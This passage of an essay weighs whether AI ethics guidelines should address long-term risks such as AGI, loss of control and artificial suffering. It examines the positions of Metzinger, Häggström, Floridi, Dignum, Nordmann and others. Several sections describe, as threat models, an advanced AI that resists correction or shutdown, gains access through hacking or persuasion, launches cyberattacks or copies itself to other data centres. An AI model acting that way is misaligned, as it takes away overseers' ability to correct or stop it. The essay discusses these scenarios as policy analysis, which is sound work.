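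Supporters can answer by choosing measures that would help in many possible futures. People save for retirement decades ahead without knowing the details of their old age, as Hendrycks and Mazeika point out. Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield took this approach when they wrote to the EU group from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge. In Avin and Belfield, in *CSER Advice to EU High-Level Expert Group on AI*, one might have expected a defence of the paragraph on longer-term concerns. They did not take it up. Instead they proposed practices that developers could adopt at once:

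- "red teams" that attack a system in order to find its weaknesses
- confidential procedures for reporting vulnerabilities
- forecasts of capabilities that matter for security
- risk assessments before the publication of sensitive research.

This reply works, but it weakens the supporters' case, because if practices like these provide most of the benefit, drafters can list them under "safety" and never mention AGI. The reply is incomplete, though, because some measures make sense only to people who have in mind larger dangers than those of, for example, software that ranks job applicants. Avin and Belfield also suggested that it might be feasible to monitor the hardware, data and skilled people that go into AI, and compared this to monitoring nuclear material.

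Their centre, CSER, later commented on the European Commission's proposal for the AI Act and conceded that regulation is not always the best tool for longer-term societal challenges. That leaves a natural role for non-binding documents, whose drafters can discuss dangers that are too uncertain to legislate about.

Shorter forecasts have since changed the argument about timing. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls that as late as 2021 people usually measured the time until a decisive breakthrough in decades. The best-known analysis of the period, by Ajeya Cotra in 2020, had a median of about thirty years. By mid-2024 many estimates were below ten years. Häggström therefore proposed dropping the label "long-term" for an event that leading experts thought possible within the decade.

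In a lecture in Lund on 13 May 2025, Häggström said he respected the claims of other problems, such as climate change, but had come to regard the handling of AI as the largest and most urgent of all (Häggström 2025, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga*, "AI is humanity's greatest question of destiny"). His reason, given in *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence*, is that once machines overtake people, everything depends on the machines' motives, and there is no convincing plan for making those motives agree with human ones.

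The council of former presidents of the UN General Assembly, which met in Seoul in 2024, has drawn a similar conclusion. In a declaration quoted by dw2blog (2025), the council called for a panel of AGI experts to provide a framework and guidelines for the Assembly to consider.

If the shorter forecasts are right, drafters can no longer justify leaving these risks out by saying that the guideline will be obsolete before the danger arrives. However, soft law works slowly, through habit and imitation, and would have only a few years to take effect. Shorter timelines therefore strengthen the case for covering these risks, but they also give less reason to rely on voluntary guidelines.

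### Research without a forecast

A guideline can call for research into a danger and regular reviews of it without predicting that the danger will occur. The EU drafters did this when they asked for investment in reducing uncertainty. Economists call the benefit of such research the value of information, and it can justify the research even for people who would reject precautions against the danger.

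Suppose a disaster would cost €1 trillion and a safeguard that prevents it would cost €3 billion. Officials think there is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If it is, the disaster has a 1% probability, and otherwise it cannot happen. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.01 × €1 trillion, or €1 billion, so the safeguard is not worth buying.

If research could settle whether the danger is real, there is a nine in ten chance that officials would learn it is not and spend nothing, and a one in ten chance that they would buy the safeguard for €3 billion. Their expected cost would be €300 million, compared with an expected loss of €1 billion without the research. The research is therefore worth up to €700 million to them, even though they are right not to buy the safeguard on their present beliefs.

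The result depends on the research being able to answer the question and on officials being willing to change course when it does. A promise to "keep the matter under review" meets neither condition if nobody has said what finding would change the policy.

This argument also applies to people who would leave the subject out because they are sure the technology will never arrive, since that is also a forecast. In 2018 a European Parliament committee published a report with chapters by Metzinger, Häggström, Brundage and Bentley. At the seminar that preceded the report, Bentley had said it was "entirely irrational" even to conceive that superhuman AI would emerge. One of his arguments was that developers could not trust an intelligence they had tested only in part. A machine with 100 inputs that can each take ten values has 10¹⁰⁰ possible situations, far too many to check.

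Häggström replied that every engineering project relies on partial testing and that no company checks every possible state of a word processor. He also pointed out that Bentley called predictions almost always wrong while making a confident one himself. In January 2019, he commented on the expert group's draft during the EU consultation, and in April he said the final version had disappointed him. He took the same position on uncertainty in his 2024 essay, where he called it "epistemically reckless" to treat uncertainty as grounds for assuming that superhuman AI is impossible or decades away.

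Philosophers have proposed wording for such a passage. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity*, 17 researchers from Oxford and New York University criticized a UN advisory body for mentioning existential risk only indirectly and with reservations, which could lead readers to doubt that the risk was serious. They proposed saying that "many domain experts" believe there is an existential threat, acknowledging that experts disagree about its probability, and recommending a search for effective ways to reduce it.

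They also suggested adapting a principle from the UN's Rio Declaration on the environment, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Limiting the principle to cost-effective measures partly addresses the worry about alarmism, since it excludes precautions that cost more than they are worth. But it leaves open how to judge cost-effectiveness when the probability of the damage is in dispute.

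### Artificial suffering

Metzinger's own main concern was that people might create machines that suffer, not that machines might overpower people. He presented the main points of his argument at the European Parliament in October 2017, more than a year before the EU draft, and set it out fully in *Artificial Suffering* (Metzinger, 2021).

He uses "synthetic phenomenology", a term that the philosopher J. Scott Jordan introduced in 1998, for conscious experience in artificial systems. Negative phenomenology is any experience that the system having it would avoid if it had the choice. Evolution has already produced an enormous quantity of it in animals, and he wants to prevent a second "explosion" in machines. His argument has three steps:

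1. Nobody should risk increasing the total amount of suffering without very good reasons, least of all when the increase could be dramatic and irreversible.
2. Artificial consciousness carries such a risk. No good theory of consciousness exists, nor any theory of suffering that applies to hardware as well as to brains, so nobody can calculate how large the risk is.
3. People who want to prevent the explosion should therefore also want to reduce this ignorance.

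He uses the first two steps to argue for a global ban, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues from the third that there is a duty to fund research on the problem. Governments could lift the ban early, refine it or extend it based on the findings.

Metzinger worries most about the potential scale of machine suffering. About 108 billion people have ever lived, and conscious machines could one day far outnumber the people alive, particularly if some were software that could run in many copies. They would not need to be intelligent, since he sees no necessary link between intelligence and the capacity to suffer. He also expects commercial pressure to build them, because a system that suffered from failure might learn faster. But he estimates that at most a few million people, including researchers, legislators and philosophers,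 will directly influence whether such machines appear. Ethics guidelines are written for many of these people, so this concern fits a guideline better than it might seem.

Critics have attacked the foundations of the argument. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024), for example, argues that Metzinger commits a category error by applying a concept to a kind of thing it does not fit. If only living creatures can suffer, there is no risk to calculate.

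Metzinger's argument, however, requires only that nobody knows that machines cannot suffer. Few specialists claim to know this. In surveys cited by the researchers who wrote to the UN body, fewer than 10% of philosophers of mind rejected consciousness in future AI systems, and about 3% of consciousness scientists denied that machines could ever have it. These opinions cannot show that the majority is right, but they do put some burden of proof on a critic who wants to treat the risk as zero.

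The wording of the ban is a harder problem, because it covers only risks taken "knowingly". Without a theory of consciousness, a laboratory can rarely know which of its projects risk creating it. A company that made a conscious system by accident, while trying to build a better assistant, would not have broken the rule. Metzinger offers some help by listing necessary conditions for suffering, beginning with consciousness and a conscious model of oneself. Engineers who reliably blocked any one of them would prevent the suffering. But they would first have to learn how to recognise these conditions in a machine, and Metzinger admits that they might also learn from this research how to build a machine that suffers.

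Including artificial suffering in a guideline can also complicate the guideline's other requirements. The Global Priorities Institute researchers point out that keeping a powerful system safe may take invasive monitoring and control, which might wrong the system if it had moral standing. A drafter who cares about both loss of control and artificial suffering would have to say which takes priority, or at least warn readers that the two can conflict.

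### What case studies and red lines add

The last argument is that guidelines are too vague. It concerns their form more than their subject, and applies to ordinary products as well as distant dangers. In his newspaper commentary, which the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre excerpted, Metzinger called the EU guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". The European research project SHERPA (2020) made the point more mildly to the European Commission, writing that existing approaches to research ethics were often too general and abstract for developers to understand and apply. It recommended "ethics by design", in which developers translate principles into specific steps at each stage of a project.

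Two insurers can accept the same abstract principle of fairness and still set prices differently. Suppose two equally large groups of drivers have claims averaging €500 and €700 a year. One insurer charges each group its average, while another charges everyone €600. The first can call its prices fair because neither group pays for the other's accidents, and the second because nobody pays more for belonging to a particular group. Both can sign a principle of fairness without changing their prices. If a case study included a ruling on the two schemes, one of the insurers might have to change its prices.

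A red line has the same effect in fewer words. Metzinger's moratorium has an end date and names the research it forbids, so a laboratory working towards artificial consciousness would know it was breaking the rule.

There are sound reasons to hesitate before listing forbidden uses. Examples go out of date, and companies may treat the list as permission for everything else or change a product just enough to fall outside a description. Drafters can reduce the first problem by making the list easy to amend, as CSER recommended when it asked that the Commission be able to add new kinds of high-risk system to the AI Act's list. Loopholes are harder to close, because a prohibition broad enough to leave none begins to resemble the abstract principle it was meant to replace.

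Concrete guidance is also easier to write for risks people have already faced. Price observes that pilots and surgeons have checklists because their professions have learned from past mistakes, and that people facing a new kind of risk lack this experience. A case study on AGI has no equivalent of the hospital records available for one on diagnosis.

Exercises can provide a partial substitute. The researchers at the Global Priorities Institute and New York University proposed that officials from different states rehearse AI crises together. In one of their scenarios, a model that anyone can download turns out to pose a biosecurity risk. In another, a system departs from its intended behaviour and launches cyberattacks or copies itself to other data centres. Participants could find out which government would have to respond, and whether it had the legal power to do so, without agreeing on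 how likely these events are.

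## The case for leaving them out

Some people who would leave these risks out of guidelines think that the machines that would pose them will never exist. Others have no firm view on that, but object that a guideline is the wrong place for the subject, or that companies profit when officials take it up. A reply that persuades the first group may not persuade the second.

### Possible in logic only

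Floridi published his reasons in *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), three years before the EU guidelines appeared. He calls "ultraintelligent" machines "utterly implausible". The term comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design even better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Floridi compares the future of AI to a dark room in an unfamiliar building, where people can panic about monsters, which stand for these machines, or turn on the light and avoid bumping into the furniture.

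Floridi develops the argument in a later article, *Ultraintelligent Machines, Singularity, and Other Sci-fi Distractions about AI* (2022). He grants that an ultraintelligent machine could exist, since the idea contains no contradiction. He also agrees that people would be in deep trouble if one appeared, but adds that they would be in even deeper trouble if the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse appeared. He argues that a possible earthquake in Japan is worth preparing for because there is evidence that earthquakes happen there. Someone now alive could also turn out to be the first immortal human, but he doesn't think that possibility is worth preparing for. He finds nothing in current or foreseeable computer science that makes ultraintelligence even remotely plausible.

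He also distrusts arguments from trends, because growth that looks exponential often levels off. He quotes a joke from *The Economist*, which noted that turkeys had grown from 13.2 pounds in 1929 to more than 30 and calculated that they would be as big as humans in 150 years.

Floridi takes AI seriously. He sees it as a new form of agency that performs tasks successfully without understanding anything, and he thinks it will do more and more of them better than people can. In his view, the danger lies in how people use it.

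The comparison between AGI and the Four Horsemen is weak, because well-funded laboratories are trying to build AGI and nobody is trying to build the Horsemen. The laboratories may fail, but a serious attempt is some evidence that AGI is feasible, and there is no such evidence for something that is merely logically possible.

Floridi's account of agency also makes his conclusion harder to defend. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) summarises the usual argument that people could lose control of an advanced system. Designers cannot specify exactly what they want, and a system can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gains resources. A capable enough system might therefore resist correction. To do so, it would have to plan effectively, but it would not have to be conscious or understand anything. If machines can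 outperform people at a growing range of tasks without understanding them, Floridi needs to explain why planning will not be one of those tasks.

Floridi's example of the Turing test is also out of date. He bet that no program would win the gold medal of the Loebner Prize, a competition based on the test, by July 2018, and none did. In 2022 he wrote that no AI had ever passed the test and that programs kept failing in the same way, using tricks from the 1960s. ChatGPT came out later that year, and by 2025 language models had passed controlled versions of the test. This is a reason to doubt his confidence about what is "realistically foreseeable", though it does not refute him, because he regarded the test as a very low bar and thought a machine could pass it without being intelligent.

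His position in 2026 is much the same. In September he told the Argentine journalist Jorge Fontevecchia that people should not try to slow AI down but adopt it intelligently and critically (Fontevecchia (2026), in *Luciano Floridi*). In November he said there was a "good fear" of AI, because it is an extremely powerful tool. He said the real fears were about who controls what, data and the environmental impact (Italpress (2026), *IA, Floridi "Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati*). According to the headline of a December interview, he described the theory of an AI apocalypse as the sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed (Instituto Humanitas Unisinos (2026), *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda*).

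### Careless people rather than dangerous machines

Dignum gives different reasons in *No, AI will not kill us all*, a September 2026 post on the blog Thinking in Public that collects her answers to journalists. According to the article *No red lines*, she and Floridi threatened to leave the EU group over the long-term passage.

She argues first that the published probabilities of human extinction from AI are opinions. Estimating a probability requires a model of the process, a class of similar past events and data to check the estimate against, and none of these exists for extinction by AI. That is why the estimates range from 10% to 99%. She adds that many of the estimates come from people with a professional or commercial stake.

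Dignum's second argument is that the risks come from how people govern AI. An AI agent needs computing power, energy, money and access rights, and people grant all of them. If a company gives an agent broad permissions and nobody supervises it, the company has failed at governance. She points out that a town can enforce a 30 km/h limit outside a school even though engineers can build cars that reach 300 km/h.

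She applies this to the usual scenarios. AI could contribute to a nuclear exchange only if a state had connected it to warning or launch systems and removed the human decision. AI can make it easier to learn how to make a biological weapon, but people still have to obtain materials, produce the agent and spread it, and regulators can detect those steps. She calls this risk "real and worth managing". She also takes seriously the possibility that a legitimate task could run out of control, as automated trading did in the "flash crash" of 2010.

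Dignum would include some catastrophic risks. A guideline based on her view could warn about pathogens and about unsupervised agents in power grids, and it would present both as failures of accountability. She would exclude machines with goals of their own, because she thinks that none exist and that current designs provide no mechanism for them.

She is right that nobody has the evidence to put the chance of extinction at 10%. But calling it negligible would also take evidence nobody has, and she does roughly that in the title of her post.

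Swoboda and colleagues call the second argument the "Argument from Human Frailty". As they reconstruct it, AI threatens humanity only in combination with human failings such as recklessness or ignorance. Since people already have good reasons to curb those failings, they have little need to spend much on studying machine takeovers. The reply depends on what "failing" means. If it means something specific, such as recklessness, disasters may happen without it. For example, several research teams could each act reasonably and still publish results that are dangerous in combination. If it means any human decision that ends in harm, the claim is true of every technology and so doesn't help someone drafting guidelines.

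Knowing which failings matter may also require studying extreme cases. "Supervise your agents" is good advice for both a bank and a frontier model developer, but how closely each should supervise depends on what its agents might do.

Dignum's emphasis on permissions resembles another argument that Swoboda and colleagues examine, that people will have many chances to intervene before a machine becomes dangerous. In the psychologist Steven Pinker's version, the answer to a computer that could bring about doomsday is "don't build one". Swoboda and colleagues think that chances to intervene after a superintelligence exists would be of little use, since it could get access by hacking or persuasion and copy itself before anyone switched it off. This reply will not persuade Floridi, because he thinks a superintelligence will never exist.

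They think it is more promising to decide earlier not to build it, but doubt that developers would recognise when to make that decision or would cooperate. No laboratory joined the six-month pause that campaigners requested in 2023. By September 2026 industry leaders were themselves calling for slower development, so cooperation looks less hopeless than it did, although agreeing on a slowdown is much harder than calling for one.

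### From "if" to "then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a more general objection years before the dispute over AI guidelines. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, was writing about nanotechnology and "human enhancement", the idea that technology might free people from ageing or let them control machines by thought. He noticed a habit among ethicists on both sides. They begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a duty that applies now. Set out in steps, the inference runs:

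1. If people could stop ageing, withholding the treatment might amount to murder.
2. Nobody has shown that stopping ageing is impossible.
3. Therefore anyone who opposes the research now is complicit in murder.

Nordmann accepts the first step as a legitimate conditional. The error comes between the second and third steps, where an unlikely possibility is assumed, without acknowledgment, to be a fact about the future. The first step alone supports only a conditional duty, which would apply once there was some reason to expect the treatment.

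He shows how trends can hide the gap. In 2002 paralysed patients using a brain–computer interface could transmit 2 bits a minute. Four years later they managed 40, or about five letters. The draft minutes of a workshop suggested that, at "a similar rate of progress", the speed might approach that of natural speech by 2020. That phrase could mean at least two things. If the speed kept rising by 9.5 bits a minute each year, patients would reach about 22 letters a minute by 2020. If it kept multiplying by 20 every four years, they would reach about 180,000. Someone speaking 150 words a minute produces roughly 750 letters, which is far more than the first figure and less than a two-hundredth of the second. The forecast therefore depends on a choice of curve that the minutes do not explain.

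Nordmann applied the criticism to AI as well. Bostrom had written that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI was "making a big assumption", and that it was therefore important to consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that this turned a lack of certainty into something like equal odds and reversed the burden of proof. He contrasted it with global warming, where people who warn of the danger have to produce evidence, and where the public and politicians satisfied themselves that the trend was real or highly plausible before looking for ways to slow it.

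Nordmann objects to the slide because ethical concern is scarce and speculation wastes it. His example of a neglected subject was deep-brain stimulation, in which doctors change patients' movements and moods with implanted electrodes. Two years later, Nordmann and Rip (2009) repeated the warning for readers in nanotechnology in *Mind the gap revisited*. Nanowerk's summary, *Ethical discussions concerning nanotechnology are often too futuristic* (2009), adds that ethicists tended to go along with the promoters' grand visions when they should have questioned them.

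The best reply is to repair the inference. A drafter can add a premise about probability and stakes, as Price does, and conclude only that the danger deserves some attention. The argument then doesn't treat a possibility as an established fact. Bostrom's conclusion, as Nordmann quotes it, was only that people should consider the possibility. Nordmann can still ask where the probability came from, and in 2007 it was reasonable to answer that there was very little evidence on which to base an estimate. But his criticism would then be about the evidence for a particular claim, not the form of the argument.

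Nordmann also offers a test that supports the case for including some long-term risks. He worried that rejecting all speculation would also rule out reasonable extrapolations, and suggested identifying these by whether they underpin currently funded research. Artificial consciousness arguably passed this test in 2018, when the EU drafters reported that laboratories in three countries had declared it their aim. AGI passes more easily, since Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) notes in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* that OpenAI, which popularised the goal, raised the largest single funding round ever for a private technology start-up.

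Passing the test would not justify including every kind of passage. Nordmann wanted ethicists to examine a promised technology as a claim on the present, asking how credible it is and whether it solves a problem anyone has. Drafters who followed his approach would ask developers to justify trying to build AGI and would leave out what AGI might do once it arrived.

### Who gains from talk of doom

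Metzinger suspected industry of wanting the longer-term risks out. Other critics suspect that parts of the industry want them in.

In the 2023 *Nature* editorial that Price answered, the editors argued, according to Swoboda and colleagues, that stories of doom encourage nations to race for AI, which brings companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. The editors also argued that such stories let a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regarded warnings of an existential threat as a diversion, and said in June 2023 that the people giving them were often investing heavily in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased outputs and the loss of privacy.

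Dignum lists harms of this kind and thinks predictions of armageddon draw attention away from them. In the Netherlands, an automated risk system helped produce false accusations of fraud against tens of thousands of families claiming childcare benefits. Some families lost their homes, and the authorities took some children into care. Australia's Robodebt scheme issued hundreds of thousands of unlawful debt notices.

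Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the predictions persist partly because they are nearly impossible to check. Ordinary hype promises results soon, so investors eventually find out whether it was true. "Deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at some undefined date, so it can attract money for much longer. He argues that danger adds to the appeal, because investors who back companies that promise to protect humanity can present extreme risk-taking as an ethical duty and themselves as guardians of the future. He connects this to longtermism, the view that protecting future generations is a central moral concern, and cites the philosopher Émile Torres's criticism that longtermists accept suffering today for the sake of those generations.

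On this view, a paragraph about self-improving AGI in an official guideline is free advertising for AI companies. A public body would be confirming that their product may become the most powerful thing ever made, while asking them to do nothing about it.

Commentators revived the charge in 2026. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, observed that warnings had returned to the news as AI companies prepared to list their shares. The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, argued that fear helps established companies obtain regulation that they can afford and new competitors cannot. His argument applies to licences and statutes but not to voluntary guidelines, which keep nobody out of a market.

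Swoboda and colleagues divide the distraction argument into two claims. The first is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- more hype and investment
- domination of the policy debate by technology executives, who favour self-regulation
- corporate framing of public discussion around future risks
- legislation aimed at future systems.

The second claim is that these effects draw attention away from present harms. They find little support for either claim. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the increase, and may also explain the fears. Executives in industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down dangers, and exaggerating them would be a risky way to avoid regulation. In 2024 California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk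 from the largest models, the opposite of what the argument predicts.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for the 2023 pause, so this assessment is not neutral. Present harms evidently still received attention, but that does not show how much more they would have received otherwise. Experiments with readers can address that question more directly. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. For instance, developers who worry about bias may want to clean their training data, while someone worried about extinction may think this does little good.

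The EU group's experience is better evidence of distraction than these general arguments. Smuha recalls that the members discussed no subject more than AGI and artificial moral agents, and they then ran out of time for the four use cases. But they spent that time disagreeing about whether to include a passage on these subjects, and the people who wanted it removed helped prolong the dispute. An early decision either way would have saved the same amount of time.

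The two suspicions of industry are compatible, because companies have different interests. A firm selling face recognition gains if a guideline names no dangerous uses, while a firm raising money to build AGI may gain if officials describe AGI as momentous. Neither interest shows whether the danger is real. Belsunces Gonçalves works from statements and documents by leading figures in the field, which are good evidence of how they talk, but his theory gives no way to tell a sincere and correct warning from a profitable one. A drafter worried about giving companies free advertising can check what a passage demands. The EU draft asked AGI researchers to observe safety conditions, which flatters them less than only saying that their work might change history.

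### A paragraph the hospital cannot use

People can object that long-term risks don't fit in practical guidelines, whatever they believe about superintelligence. A hospital that buys diagnostic software needs to know whether it works equally well for all patients, who is responsible for mistakes and how staff can override it. If the hospital's checklist also asked about self-improving AGI, staff would have to answer "not applicable" every time and might begin to skim the questions that matter.

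Benthall uses a formula in which risk is the product of a hazard, the value exposed to it and the vulnerability of what is exposed, or *R* = *H* × *E* × *V*. In talk of extinction, the exposure is enormous because it includes every human life, but the hazard is often just "AI". Reducing a risk requires changing one of the three terms, and "AI" is too vague to act on.

Some of the sceptics had already worked on guidance tailored to the people who would use it. Floridi chaired a committee of 12 experts, including Dignum, that published its own proposals three weeks before the EU draft. *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018) recommended working with professional associations to develop industry-specific frameworks for explaining AI decisions. It also reviewed six earlier sets of principles and condensed their 47 principles into five. One of the five, non-maleficence, covered privacy,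 security and the warning in the Asilomar Principles of 2017 about AI that recursively improves itself. A drafter can likewise keep the duty to prevent harm without including a paragraph on any particular kind of AI.

Superintelligence is irrelevant to a hospital's work, which is a good reason to keep it off a hospital's checklist but a weaker reason to keep it out of a document that also addresses governments and researchers, who can decide what to fund and build. The final EU text put the longer-term concerns after the assessment list, where a hospital could ignore them. The 2018 draft had also described a hazard, that a system might lose its alignment with human values as it rebuilt itself. The group cut that explanation, which made the passage less useful to the few readers who could have acted on it.

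Opponents of including these risks can answer that if only a few laboratories can act on them, officials should write to those laboratories directly. That would be more efficient, but only if officials actually did it.

### Doubtful passages and dated examples

Guidelines depend on persuasion because nobody enforces them. If a manager thinks a passage on catastrophic risk reads like science fiction, they may take the rest less seriously, including the parts on bias and privacy. This matters less for a statute, since people have to obey it even if they find it silly.

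Forecasts are especially likely to embarrass the people who make them. Floridi collects examples, including Bill Gates's 2004 claim that spam would be solved within two years and Robert Metcalfe's 1995 prediction that the internet would collapse in 1996. Metcalfe, a co-inventor of Ethernet, retracted his prediction in 1997 by putting his article in a food processor and drinking it. A public body cannot retract a guideline so easily, particularly if legislators have begun to cite it.

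But sceptical forecasts can also become outdated, as Floridi's remark about the Turing test did. The same could happen to the EU group's claims that AGI lay in "the very distant future" and that "many others" found the examples unrealistic. What sounds respectable changes too. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions a 2023 speech to the European Parliament in which Ursula von der Leyen echoed the Center for AI Safety's warning about the "risk of extinction from AI". She was president of the Commission, which had published the guidelines in 2019. Leaving the subject out can also make a guideline less credible to people who take these risks seriously, as Häggström's disappointment with the EU text shows. Whether including or omitting the subject loses more credibility depends on the readers, and the answer probably changed between 2019 and 2026.

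Apart from lack of time, the main reason for omitting case studies is also that they date quickly. A case on medical diagnosis written in 2018 would probably have described software that classifies scans, and little in it would have applied to a doctor who puts a patient's history into a general-purpose chatbot. A detailed case also contains more claims that could be wrong than a principle does, and an insurer who finds one error about how premiums work can use it as an excuse to dismiss the conclusion.

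This objection is weaker against past cases such as Robodebt, whose facts will not change when the technology does. Dignum's third example is the British Post Office, which took hundreds of people who ran its branches to court because its accounting software produced wrong figures and nobody would challenge them. The software was not AI, but the case is still relevant to AI because the failure was in how an institution treated a computer's output. Drafters who worry about durability therefore have a reason to prefer real cases to invented ones, but not to leave cases out. They cannot do this for superintelligence, which has no past cases.

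## Proposals that try to satisfy both sides

In their advice to the EU group, Avin and Belfield avoided the dispute over AGI by proposing practices that developers could adopt whatever they believed about it. Other writers have worked out more general compromises for people who disagree about distant risks but have to write a text together. Critics can object that these compromises hide the disagreement instead of settling it. This matters most after the text is published, when people who did not help draft it have to apply or revise it.

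### One duty, two reasons

Drafters can agree on a measure and leave out their reasons for it. The idea comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who asked in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994) how judges who disagree about basic values manage to decide cases together. He argued that they often agree on the result and a narrow explanation for it without sharing a deeper theory, which he called an incompletely theorised agreement. Similarly, people may support the same law protecting endangered species because they feel obligations to nature, because they value stable ecosystems, or because an obscure species might provide a medicine. Sunstein wrote in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995) that when people cannot agree on an abstraction, they move to something more particular.

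People usually agree on AI principles only in the abstract. Sunstein recognized the same pattern in laws that tell an agency to provide "a margin of safety" and leave officials to decide how large it should be.

*Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends Sunstein's approach for AI policy when a disagreement is unlikely to end soon and some action is urgent. For example, one researcher may worry that criminals will misuse a published language model, while another worries about the open development of much more advanced AI. Both can support more caution about publishing research that others could misuse. Stix, like Smuha, coordinated the EU expert group, but she states that the proposal uses no information from that work.

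Suppose a drafting group agrees on this duty:

> The operator of an AI system must be able to shut it down at any time, and must test this once a year.

One member supports it for patient safety, because software that adjusts drug doses could malfunction. Another worries about loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Someone who shares Floridi's view of superintelligence and someone who shares Häggström's could both sign it, though they would have different risks in mind.

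| | Patient safety | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Most important systems | Those that treat or monitor patients | The most capable ones, including research models |
| Main obstacle to shutdown | Faulty equipment or untrained staff | The system itself |
| Successful shutdown | Staff take over without interrupting treatment | Every copy stops quickly |
| Useful test | A drill on the ward | Experts look for ways the system could evade shutdown |

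A guideline that omits the reasons for a duty also fails to show how much effort the duty deserves. Suppose a drill costs a hospital €5,000 a year and prevents €8,000 of harm to patients on average, while the expert test costs €200,000. Patient safety justifies only the drill. If the guideline does not mention loss of control, a developer can reasonably stop at the drill too.

The duty could also disappear. Some years later, a company might ask to exempt research models that no patient will ever encounter. An official who assumes the duty exists to protect patients, and who has never heard the argument about loss of control, would see no harm in agreeing, although these are the models that most worried the other member. Conversely, an official who thought the duty was about superintelligence might exempt simple hospital software.

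Stix and Maas acknowledge that such agreements can be brittle in this way, because nobody has worked out where they will break down. They also call these agreements a stopgap. People who settle quickly on one measure may cut short a conversation that would have led to a better one. Members satisfied with an off switch, for instance, may never discuss whether some systems should control drug pumps at all.

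Stix and Maas think the worst result is an agreement on wording as vague as "responsible AI development", which hides the dispute and leads to no action. They therefore want these agreements tied to concrete measures. The annual shutdown test meets that standard, but a call for "appropriate human oversight" would not.

A short explanatory note could record both reasons and say that some members supported each. This would protect the duty from later officials, but it would make the compromise less attractive, because a sceptic who would sign the duty might refuse to sign a note about loss of control. Without the note, the sceptic might still worry that others would cite the signature as support for that reason, and people who fear loss of control would have a duty that most readers would take to be about faulty equipment.

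### Common causes

Another approach is to look for problems that matter to both sides. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) argue in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* that people worried about the distant future should care about present research and policy because these could shape what comes later. People working on present harms could also benefit from the other camp's work on forecasting and contingencies.

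Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, calls the two camps presentists and futurists. He thinks both should oppose researchers who pursue AI purely for its intellectual interest, and proposes that they work together on social norms, technical research and policy. His example of technical research is a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues on preventing unintended harm from AI systems. They wrote about near-term systems, but Amodei considered the same problems relevant to long-term AI. One problem is that a system may fail in conditions unlike those of its training. A guideline could tell developers to test for such failures, which would help a hospital that changes its scanners and might also help with far more capable systems.

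Baum advises emphasising near-term issues because researchers and officials are more receptive to them, and hopes that some of them will later care about the long term. A presentist could object that this uses present harms to recruit people to another cause. Baum also acknowledges that many futurists hold an ethical view on which most near-term issues are trivial compared with a technology that could transform civilisation. The overlap between the two sides may therefore include only a small part of what futurists care about, and anyone dividing a fixed budget would still have to choose between near-term and long-term work.

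Baum also suggests wording policy so generally that it survives changes in technology, for example "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society". Such wording would not settle much, because two insurers with opposite ideas of fair pricing could both claim to comply. In *Medium-term artificial intelligence and society*, Baum (2020) later proposed that the period between near and long term matters to both camps. Drafters could use this idea to set a horizon of, say, ten years, and would then have to argue only about what might happen within it.

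Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, makes the stronger claim that ordinary harms could themselves add up to an existential catastrophe. She contrasts decisive risk, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with accumulative risk, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse. In her scenario for 2040, manipulation, surveillance, insecure devices and mass unemployment have eroded trust. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, markets crash, governments fail to coordinate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

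The argument depends on how strongly the disruptions affect one another. Suppose there are five, each with a 1 in 10 chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of all five in the same year is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. If each one raises the chance of the next to 1 in 2, the chance of all five is 0.1 × 0.5⁴, or 1 in 160. Nobody has measured these links for AI, and Kasirzadeh calls for simulations to test the hypothesis.

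She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid global effects of COVID-19 showed. The pandemic is good evidence that disruption spreads, but societies recovered from it, so it gives little reason to think a collapse would be permanent. Her argument is more convincing for accumulative catastrophic risk, which she calls the weaker version.

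A guideline based on Kasirzadeh's account could ask the regulators of banks, hospitals and power grids to share reports of AI failures, and assign one body to look for combined effects. Sceptics such as Dignum might welcome this, because most of the failures would be failures of governance, though they might see no need to call the danger existential. People worried about a decisive event would find it insufficient, because a single dangerous system might cause no trouble in any sector until it was too late. Kasirzadeh agrees that decisive risks need other measures, and proposes centralised oversight of advanced AI development alongside the shared monitoring. But a drafter who included that oversight would have to justify it, which would reopen the argument about superintelligence.

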